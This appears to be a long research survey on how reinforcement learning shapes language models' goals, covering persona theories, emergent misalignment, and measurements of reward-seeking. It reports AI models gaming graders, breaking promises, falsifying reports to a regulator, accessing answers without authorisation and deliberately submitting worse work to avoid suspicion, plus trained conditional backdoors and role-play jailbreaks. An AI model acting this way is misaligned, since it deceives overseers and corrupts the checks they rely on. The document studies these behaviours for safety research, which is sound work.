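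The preferred word still did not come first in nearly two-thirds of tests. When the researchers raised the value of an option in the user's list, the model didn't choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as reflecting the assistant's confidence in its own course, not how desirable the word is. Similarly, Han's trained models gave unclear answers when asked about the rewarded emoji outside the maze, and he doesn't think they like the ruler in general.

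If RL usually works this way, a model inherits some of the features that make up a goal from pretraining, and these look human, while RL determines what the goal is about. Researchers could then tell that a model judges things to be going well without knowing what it is trying to do. A model that aims at a user's good and one that aims at the user's approval would usually register success at the same moments. When what is good for the user differs from what the user approves of, researchers might be able to distinguish the two models by checking which outcome raises the axis. Jiang and colleagues have taken a first step by measuring the axis on ordinary prompts. After post-training, it was lower on politically sensitive questions than on requests to extract information, which is some evidence of what the training favoured.

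### New to the model, foreign to people

People may be able to understand a feature even if RL added it to the model. Developers invented the template for tool calls, for example, so the base model had little chance to learn it from ordinary text, and the feature that responds to it may well be new to the model. Anyone who has read the template's documentation can still understand the feature.

Pretraining rewards good prediction, not features that people can read, so a base model may already have features that match no human concept. If so, the finding that RL mostly reweights inherited features would be little evidence of whether the result is human. For example, the researchers think the original models already had the machinery for the 50 and 16 features that seemed to carry RL's gains to new subjects, but didn't normally activate it. They picked these features by how much more active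 they were in the RL version, not by the words they respond to, and they don't report what any of them mean.

A feature that was both new and alien would be hard to recognise in these studies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* gives meanings, such as drawing a conclusion or introducing an assumption, for five of the 35 features that appeared only with the hardest problems. The researchers regard the other 30 as probable statistical artefacts because they promote rare words. They may well be right, but an alien feature would look much the same, and they ran no test to tell the two apart. One test would be to check whether the features reappear in a second training run and whether removing them changes the model's answers.

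Other features may never have made it into a dictionary. The autoencoder that Du and colleagues used leaves about half of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and that share rose from 52.1% to 53.9% during RL. RL may have added something the autoencoder couldn't describe, though so small a rise could have other causes. The three-model crosscoder learned from web text and from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so it was unlikely to learn a feature that is active only in the trained model's own unusual solutions. Naming a feature by the texts that activate it most also favours features that people can already name.

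The short training is another reason for caution. The difficulty study ran for 58 steps, and the crosscoder study made a single pass through its problems. New procedures can take thousands of iterations to spread, as they did in the small model that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained on an artificial language. Nobody has published this kind of comparison for a model trained at the scale of the strongest current systems, where unfamiliar features would have had the most time to form.

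The existing tools also need a test on a case where the answer is known. Researchers could use RL to train a model on a task that requires a feature pretraining can't have supplied, and check whether an autoencoder or crosscoder finds it. Du and colleagues designed a synthetic benchmark with known features for this purpose, but their paper gives no results from it.

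## 2025 to 2026: whether a trained model's goals are those of a human-like character

Pretraining seems to supply a representation of things going well or badly, which RL then attaches to particular outcomes. Marks and colleagues propose a way to guess which outcomes a trained model will favour in cases its training never covered. In their *persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant. To predict what an AI assistant will do, one should therefore ask what the Assistant is like. On this view, its goals are those of a character built from the traits of the real people, fictional people and fictional machines in the training text.

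Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers. They accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as a format for calling tools, but they interpret this as the network learning that the Assistant has the skill.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If the prompt is *x* and training favours the answer *y*, the probability of each possible character *c* changes according to Bayes' rule:

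P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*c*) · P(*y* | *x*, *c*)

Suppose the network starts with three candidates for the Assistant's character. A careful helper's code contains an undisclosed security hole 0.1% of the time, a careless programmer's 10% of the time and a saboteur's 50% of the time. The network is then trained on one example after another of the Assistant writing insecure code.

| Character | At the start | After 1 insecure answer | After 2 | After 3 |
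|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 98.9% | 40% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| Careless programmer | 1% | 40% | 28% | 7% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 20% | 71% | 93% |

The careless programmer starts out ten times as likely as the saboteur but ends up less likely, because the saboteur leaves security holes more consistently. If the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class, all three characters would have supplied it, so the probabilities would not have changed.

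Real networks don't do this calculation, and its result depends heavily on which candidates are listed. Someone who sabotages code but is kind and honest about everything else would explain the examples just as well as the saboteur. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, suggested that models don't settle on that character because it is a very odd personality that pretraining data wouldn't contain.

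### What insecure code taught

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the resulting models praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

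Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or any of several other subjects also made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

In their most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues used RL to train OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned on unrelated questions. Example answers written by another model might convey a villain's manner of speaking, but a reward is only a number, so they think the misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, which fits the general rule that RL strengthens whatever a model is already inclined to do.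 In their written reasoning, the trained models sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

Evans told Qureshi about an experiment whose training data contained no bad behaviour. His team wrote 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite soup or composer, all of which were true of Hitler. After training on them, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although none of the facts were about politics.

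One objection to the persona account is that it explains too much. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so if the models had stayed harmless, its supporters could have said that the theory predicted this. But Betley's training answers put a vulnerability in nearly every short piece of code and never mention it, which isn't how careless people write. The Hitler result is also hard to explain any other way. However, the account doesn't predict how often a model will misbehave or explain why the rate varies so much. When Nadaf repeated the code experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the classroom version 4.5 to 8.0%, the opposite of the order the account predicts.

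### Evidence that the characters came first

If post-training selects a character, the network should already represent it. Wang and colleagues looked for such representations with a sparse autoencoder fitted to GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad answers, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. The "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

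Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. A satirist who recommends robbing a bank doesn't want anyone to rob one, so a model drawing on these features may give harmful advice without having harmful goals. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. No trained model behaved quite like a model steered with any single feature, so training probably brought out a mixture of personas rather than one malicious character with consistent goals. The helpful persona was also easy to restore, since further training on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that the insecure code had caused.

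Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely sources and found stories about villains and domination.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on timing, because it uses saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from throughout pretraining. The researchers had each copy continue texts about, say, a character who means harm and one who doesn't, then subtracted the model's average activity in one case from its average in the other to get a direction for that trait. Directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These directions still steered the finished model after training on examples, on preferences and by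 RL with checkable answers. Preference training did most to suppress the evil and sycophantic traits, and the RL stage made only a marginal further difference.

The Assistant also seems to draw on human characters learned in pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activity in those roles from the activity when the models behaved normally. They then added the resulting direction to two base models that were completing phrases such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards therapists and consultants and away from religious callings. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human types and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

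Their results also suggest that the models keep to the Assistant character only loosely. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis, but they drifted away when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Limiting how far the models' internal activity could drift cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that use a role to get around safety training) by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

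### Evidence that fits less well

Nadaf tried to show that a persona representation causes emergent misalignment. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious, then used the differences in the model's activity to find a small set of directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones had no effect. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have prevented that learning rather than only stopping the behaviour from generalising. The directions also came from a model that had already undergone post-training, so it is unclear whether they originated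 in pretraining.

Emergent misalignment may also damage a model's ability to play different characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Models trained on insecure code also answered less consistently when playing the same person. Their general knowledge didn't measurably suffer, and they could still follow instructions. If training had only selected a darker character, the models should have remained better at playing the others. Costa and Vicente think that training both selects a darker character and damages the ability to play others.

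*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that explanations of this kind depend on complicated manipulations of a model's activity which researchers define subjectively. The objection has some merit, since a researcher who contrasts "evil" prompts with "kind" ones will get a direction called evil. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did not need such labels in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that a model's activity on a test question before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answer to that question would be afterwards, including in base models. This supports the claim that the pattern exists before fine-tuning, but doesn't show that the pattern is a character.

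### Whose goals they are

Even if the Assistant is a human-like character, something else in the network might have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on what those goals would be made of.

| View | What has the goals | What the goals would be made of |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the Assistant, since the network just runs the simulation | Human-like traits |
| Actor | Another character who is playing the Assistant | Human-like traits, but not the visible ones |
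| Narrative | The story that the network is continuing | Plots from the training text |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character to run | Something predictable from the reward |
| Shoggoth | The network itself | Possibly nothing human |

The router is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the system deceives the user although neither character lies, and a search for a representation of lying might find nothing.

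Conditional switches of this kind are easy to train. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they involved seafood, in which case they were poisonous. The model then behaved well on nearly everything. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

Marks and colleagues also ran a test whose result counts against the simplest version of their theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in the user's voice, which said that a coin flip would decide the next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, including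 ones with the sides swapped, the model gave the side assigned to the preferred task a much higher probability, while the base model it came from usually gave each side about 50%.

A pure simulator would give heads and tails equal odds. The Assistant isn't speaking at that point, so the preference has spread beyond the character's own lines. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has taken on the preference. On the narrative view, the network has learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Defenders of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits affect whatever else the network writes. A more mundane possibility, at least for the water supply example, is that a model trained hard against harmful text avoids any word that leads towards it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does change the subject when asked to continue a document on making anthrax. Repeating the test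 with pairs of harmless tasks, one liked and one disliked, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Other behaviour is evidence against a hidden agent that is always active. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a file and continued with the file's formatting data, much as a base model would. Marks and colleagues don't think any of these observations settles the question.

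### Why reinforcement might reuse a character

AlphaZero is a counterexample to any claim that goals need a character. It learned to pursue wins without training on text about people and their goals, so Marks and colleagues class its agency as necessarily shoggoth-like. They therefore need a reason to expect something different from RL on a language model.

One reason is that post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, though they admit the evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar ciphers, but Donoway and colleagues found signs that small models can learn hard chess puzzles from scratch.

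Their stronger reason is that playing a character is an easy way to earn the reward. Pretraining has already taught the network to model agents with many different aims, and post-training can adapt that ability to a new agent. The behaviour that developers reward in an assistant is also what a helpful, knowledgeable person might do. They argue that evolution similarly reuses what already exists, as when vertebrates evolved wings and flippers by modifying the same forelimb bones.

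The argument depends on what the model is trained to do. A model can easily earn reward for polite, accurate conversation by playing a polite, accurate person. Marks and colleagues suggest that earning reward this way might be harder in settings no person has experienced, such as running hundreds of factories directly or interpreting raw data from industrial sensors. Even ordinary post-training adds some features that the base model lacked. One study they cite estimated that these make up under 1% of the total, and many concern things specific to assistants, such as refusals.

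### Whether strong reinforcement outgrows the character

Some critics accept the persona account for today's assistants but expect it to fail for much more capable ones. Pretraining text contains no output from a superintelligence, only stories about superintelligences written by people of ordinary intelligence. If large amounts of RL on mathematics and code take a model beyond any character it has read about, it must extrapolate how the Assistant would think and what it would value. These critics argue that RL is so unlike the way people mature that the resulting model would probably not want what people would want after growing wiser. Since they also accept Yudkowsky's view that value is fragile, they think even a moderate difference in values could be disastrous.

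This argument is weakest in its step from ability to values. Compassion doesn't seem to require a particular level of intelligence, and traits that training has reinforced for a long time may well persist as the model improves. Developers can also alternate RL on hard problems with training on character. But nobody has tested whether the traits survive RL at the scale the critics have in mind. The RL stage in OLMo-3's training barely affected the traits, but that model had 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a system trained far more heavily.

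Another criticism is that, although training on examples can look like a choice between characters, enough RL pressure can make the reasoning that models write before they answer harder for people to read and a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer. If RL only made the model more like one person and less like another, the reasoning should stay human. On this view, weak RL amplifies existing characters, while strong RL favours whatever earns reward, whether or not any character would do it. But unreadable reasoning is better evidence about how a model pursues its goals than about what those goals are. AlphaZero's later layers, for example, are hard to interpret, but its goal is still to win. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account predicts readable reasoning, because a network may treat the reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or merely as a calculation that helps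 to produce what the Assistant says.

Between selection and replacement is the position that the Assistant survives but RL gradually distorts it. Its concept of honesty might come to allow convenient exaggeration if exaggeration earns reward, and it might start gathering resources in order to be helpful but end up pursuing them for their own sake. The resulting goals would derive from human ones but match no character in the training text. A researcher might still recognise the concept of honesty inside such a model without noticing that it now covered different behaviour.

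Marks and colleagues argue that models reuse what they learned in pretraining partly because post-training teaches them little that is new. They expect this argument to weaken as post-training grows, since more training gives the network more chance to develop goals outside any character. They hadn't noticed their account predicting behaviour any worse during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly, though this was only an impression. By mid-2026, Evans similarly guessed that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models worked through personas. He saw reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grader) as a possible exception, because a drive to maximise reward might not be fully part of the Assistant.

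## 2025 to 2026: models that aim at whatever grades them

A drive to maximise reward, which Evans raises as a possible exception to the persona account, needs a target. When the reward came from human ratings, a model that pursued it was in effect pursuing people's approval. In RL with checkable answers, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, writes that RL on language models has worked best in areas with clearly defined rewards, such as coding and mathematics. A model trained this way may still form a concept of whatever scores it. That concept could be one people already have, such as an examiner, or something that only resembles one.

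### Seeking reward and hacking it

*Reward-seeking* means working out what would score well and acting on it, while reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A well-known boat-racing program that spun in circles for points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a reward or a grader. A language model that could write code to fake a test result, but doesn't because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it, and it looks honest to anyone who sees only the finished code.

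Counting hacks is therefore a poor way to measure reward-seeking. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a way around this. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and at greater length in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

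Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users over the grader because it expected graders to reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, written as though a claim about the grader were true. The documents described what each party rewards but never how AI models behave, because a model could copy behaviour it had read about.

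The first version of the experiment failed because it gave the model a belief about only one party. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that follows its grader's taste might be trying to serve users, assuming that users want the same thing.

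So they set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants feature *f* and, say, the users want the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's answers that show *f*, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants *f*, users want not-*f*) − logit R(grader wants not-*f*, users want *f*)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If 90% of the first copy's answers show *f* and 50% of the second copy's do, Δ is about 2.2. A model that ignores both parties scores zero, and one that sides with the users scores below zero. The logit keeps the measure from flattening out when a feature is already very common or very rare.

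The features were coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Besides the grader, the parties were users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law that a model would have little reason to care about.

### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one RL run that trained for capability and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

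In every pairing that included the grader, the average gap in the grader's favour was larger late in the run than early. In pairings without the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving breaking a promise, but weaker and less certain on two of the other sets.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while the leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

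| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

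The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader rewards honesty cut broken promises to 9%. By default, the late version behaved much like a model that expects its grader to reward finished work. The paper's main worry is that the model's good behaviour could also depend on what it expects the grader to reward. If developers penalise such a model for lying, they may teach it only that graders check for lies in this kind of task.

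A later version might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often. Højmark and colleagues checked these explanations and others and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. The flat results for users, leadership and EU law are also evidence against them, since better recall should have widened those gaps too. The team also tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. On the three other sets of tasks, it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original gpt-oss-120b already did.

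Learning to cheat also increased reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately trained two models to exploit their graders. For one of the three features, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

All this concerns coding tasks, and the main result comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's developers have published versions from before and after its RL with checkable answers. The model may have had too little RL, or may be too weak to think about how it is scored, but the result does show that RL graded by a program doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

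### Why a general strategy spreads

RL might teach a model to think about its grader because doing so increases reward in almost every training environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to motivate the hypothesis that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

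A small example shows how variety could do this. Suppose a model makes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over ten training environments. In each environment, 5% of its attempts use a trick that works only there, such as a pattern of code that happens to pass the tests. Another 1% use a general strategy of working out what the grader checks and supplying it. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

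The average reward is 0.06, so the policy-gradient formula gives the general strategy a push of 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.0094. A local trick gets a push of 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.047 in its own environment, but only a tenth of attempts are made there, so its overall push is 0.0047. The general strategy therefore gets twice the push, even though it starts out a fifth as common. The last two columns below show how often the model uses each one by the time 99% of its attempts succeed.

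| Environments | Push on the general strategy | Push on each local trick | General strategy at the end | Local trick at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0094 | 0.0470 | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 0.0094 | 0.0094 | 16.5% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 0.0094 | 0.0047 | 98.9% | 0.1% |

With five environments, the trick and the general strategy grow at the same rate, so the trick keeps its lead. If the general strategy had started at 0.1%, it would have needed more than 50 environments to overtake the trick. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training similarly makes up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking.

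The example assumes that everything the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over to the others, and that nothing it learns about a trick does. In real training, both carry over partly. The example also leaves out another general strategy, doing what the user meant. When the grader rewards exactly that, varied environments help both general strategies equally.

The two separate when a grader makes mistakes, and the rule that Soubki and colleagues give for the side effects of reward shows by how much. In full, it is

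ΔT = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω · Δ*s*]

The covariance, called selection, is the part described earlier. T is the average level of a trait, *s* is its level in one answer, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. The other part, transmission, is any change in how much of the trait the *same* answer has after the update. It is zero for a trait that is visible in the text itself, such as agreeing with a wrong suggestion.

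Suppose half of a model's answers aim at the grader and half at what the user meant. Both kinds earn the same reward in nine environments, but in a tenth, faulty tests pass only the answers aimed at the grader. Let ω be 1 plus 0.2 times an answer's advantage. In the tenth environment, ω is 1.1 for the answers aimed at the grader and 0.9 for the others, and in the other nine it is 1 for both. Across all ten environments, the covariance between ω and aiming at the grader is 0.005, so one update raises the share of answers aimed at the grader by half a percentage point. If the change carries over to every environment, the share reaches about 88% after 100 updates. The nine sound graders don't reverse this, because they reward both kinds of answer equally.

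### A grader that is nobody in particular

Højmark and colleagues collected the published cases of models that seem to think about their graders. Several come from *system cards*, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

- In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that versions from early in training speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check, and tailored their work to it. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.
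- In the card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic described a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- In the card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that linear probes could tell apart environments that were easier and harder to exploit. The distinction grew during training, and so did unspoken reasoning about graders. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

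The o3 versions behaved similarly. In some tests, they opened or searched for grading scripts in up to a third of samples. In one case, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4.

Unlike the sycophantic assistants, which adjusted to a user in the conversation, none of these models was trying to please a particular person. The grader is "anyone" in the Mythos case, hypothetical in the Opus case, and a file in the o3 cases.

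### A familiar motive under a new name

On one reading, the model is drawing on a concept of an exam-taker that it learned in pretraining. People often write about guessing what an examiner wants, teaching to the test and tidying up before an inspection. Programmers write about automated tests, and researchers write about reward models. A base model therefore has what it needs to represent a grader that isn't a particular person, including one that is a program.

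What o3 wrote fits this reading. While deciding whether to break its promise, a late version wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and worked through which tests would run, much as an exam candidate goes over a mark scheme. Ordinary prose about a grader was also enough to change the model's behaviour, so whatever the model aims at must be close to what people mean by "grader".

Højmark and colleagues make a similar argument for why their method should work. They call the user, the developer and the grader natural abstractions, the term Wentworth used, because any capable model has strong reason to represent whatever assigns its reward. They expect these representations to sharpen as models improve. This supports the idea that a model will have some concept of what assigns its reward, but it is weaker support for that concept being a human one, because the argument would apply equally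 to a learner never trained on text about exams.

o3 barely moved towards its leadership when the leadership disagreed with the users, which suggests that RL did not strengthen a general wish to please those in charge. A better human comparison is a student who cares about the mark and not much about the teacher.

### A human label on changing content

On the other reading, training starts from the human concept of an examiner and changes it until the word "examiner" no longer fits. In a post on *metagaming* (reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model is in), OpenAI notes that models may use "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably or drift between the two. Few people would confuse a lesson with a final exam, which has a set date and subject and then ends. For a model, the difference between training and evaluation may not have mattered, because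 thinking about a scorer helped in both.

The word also doesn't specify what the model is aiming for. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists several targets that training could favour about equally. One model might seek reward over the current training episode, while another might seek the return that training credits to a single action. The two could behave alike throughout training, and a researcher would probably call both grader-pleasers. The human idea of a good mark doesn't determine which target a model has, because people never needed to distinguish them.

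This kind of drift would show up in the transmission term of the equation. Suppose a researcher tracks a direction in a network that responds to thoughts about the grader, and its average strength is 0.40. An update makes answers with more of it more common, which adds 0.05. But the update also changes how the model represents the idea, so the same answers now register 0.02 less on that direction. The average rises to 0.43, and someone who watched only the average would see a familiar motive growing. In their tests on internal features, Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the layers after the one they measured, which fixes the transmission term at zero. That was sensible for checking the equation, but it meant they couldn't test whether concepts drift.

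Anthropic's finding about exploitable environments could fit either human concepts or alien features. The difference between a task that can be exploited and one that can't is familiar to people, since schoolchildren know which teachers don't check homework. But a model that sorts every task by how easily it can fool the scorer might learn to rely on cues that no student would think of, and a probe fitted to labelled examples would not show which cues it used.

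### Telling the readings apart

The Højmark method could directly test whether a model has learned the human concept of "whoever marks my work". Researchers could put an automated grader in conflict with a human examiner, using documents that make the examiner's score the one that counts. A model that learned the human concept should switch to the examiner, while one that stayed with the automated grader would be aiming at something narrower.

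Documents could also tell the model that training is over and that nobody will score its answers again. Students who have left school mostly stop writing for the examiner, so a motive inherited from people should fade, and the model's other habits should then determine its behaviour. If the model kept looking for a grader, the concept would no longer have its human meaning. This matters in practice because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker's behaviour has nothing to constrain it once there is no grader to satisfy. The result would still need careful interpretation, since a model might believe the documents and keep the behaviour out of habit.

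A third test would use saved copies of a model. Researchers could look for a direction in the base model that responds to stories about driving tests, audits and school inspections, then follow it through RL. Under the familiar reading, that direction should already exist before RL, as the persona directions did in OLMo 3, and steering the finished model with it should change how the model treats its grader. If the content had drifted, the direction that drives the finished model's behaviour would respond only weakly to those stories, or strongly to things no one would call grading, such as a file name or a time limit.

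A suitable model is hard to find. Olmo 3 has public copies from before and after its RL, but it showed no sign of reward-seeking in vigji's test. The o3 versions clearly showed reward-seeking, but only OpenAI and its partners can examine their internals.

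## 2026: superhuman mathematics and the need for new concepts

Mathematics is a more public test of whether heavily trained language models form concepts that people lack, because a system that proves a theorem has to write its argument down. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that no mathematician who tried them had solved. If surpassing all human performance requires concepts that aren't in human text, some of them should appear in these proofs, much as AlphaZero's plans contained ideas that grandmasters had to learn.

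### Three kinds of novelty

A proof can be a new *combination* of known ideas. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

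A proof can also contain a new *object* that can be defined in familiar terms. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, singled out a "simple, easy-to-describe non-sofic group" among OpenAI's summer results. A group is a system of symmetries, and it is sofic, roughly, if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Mathematicians had known the definition for years but had no example of a group that was not sofic.

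The third possibility is a concept that nobody can state without first building a new theory. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) takes as its standard motives and perfectoid spaces, two ideas from modern geometry that need a long chain of definitions to introduce. A new object differs from a new theory only in degree, since any definition can in principle be unfolded into simpler ones. Mathematicians have even written out perfectoid spaces in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs step by step. In practice, the difference is how much specialists have to learn to understand the idea, so a reasonable test is whether they can follow, restate and simplify a result, and how long that takes.

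Xie looked for all three in 38 of the 372 groups of papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. Claude Fable 5.1 read each group's main argument, picked out up to three devices, traced them through the proof and searched the literature for earlier versions. It graded many of the devices as new and many others as new combinations, but found no new theory on the scale of motives. I wouldn't put much weight on any single verdict, because Xie chose the most famous problems and one AI system was grading another. The absence of a new theory is more convincing, because a theory is much harder to overlook than a lemma.

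### A strange code for unique games

A *unique game* is a list of constraints on pairs of variables. Each variable takes one label from a fixed set, and for each label of one variable, a constraint permits exactly one label of the other. With labels 0 to 4, wrapping around from 4 to 0, the constraints might be y = x + 1, z = y + 2 and z = x + 4. The first two imply z = x + 3, so at most two of the three can hold.

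If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, because guessing one label determines all the labels connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard once a few constraints may fail. If he is right, then with enough labels, distinguishing games where 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from games where at most 1% can is as hard as any problem in NP, a class that includes the hardest scheduling and logic puzzles.

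Proving this requires turning a logic puzzle into a game where nearly all the constraints can be satisfied if the puzzle has a solution, and nearly all must be broken if it doesn't. The usual method encodes each answer as a very long string, checks a few places in it and adds random noise. Correctly encoded answers have to pass the checks despite the noise, and faked ones have to fail.

A majority vote shows how this could work. The meaning of 101 random bits could be defined as their majority value. Flipping every bit flips the majority, so the code is consistent under a change of label. If noise flips one bit, the result changes only about 8% of the time for someone who uses the majority, but every time for someone who uses the parity (whether the number of ones is odd). Parity is a *linear* function of the bits.

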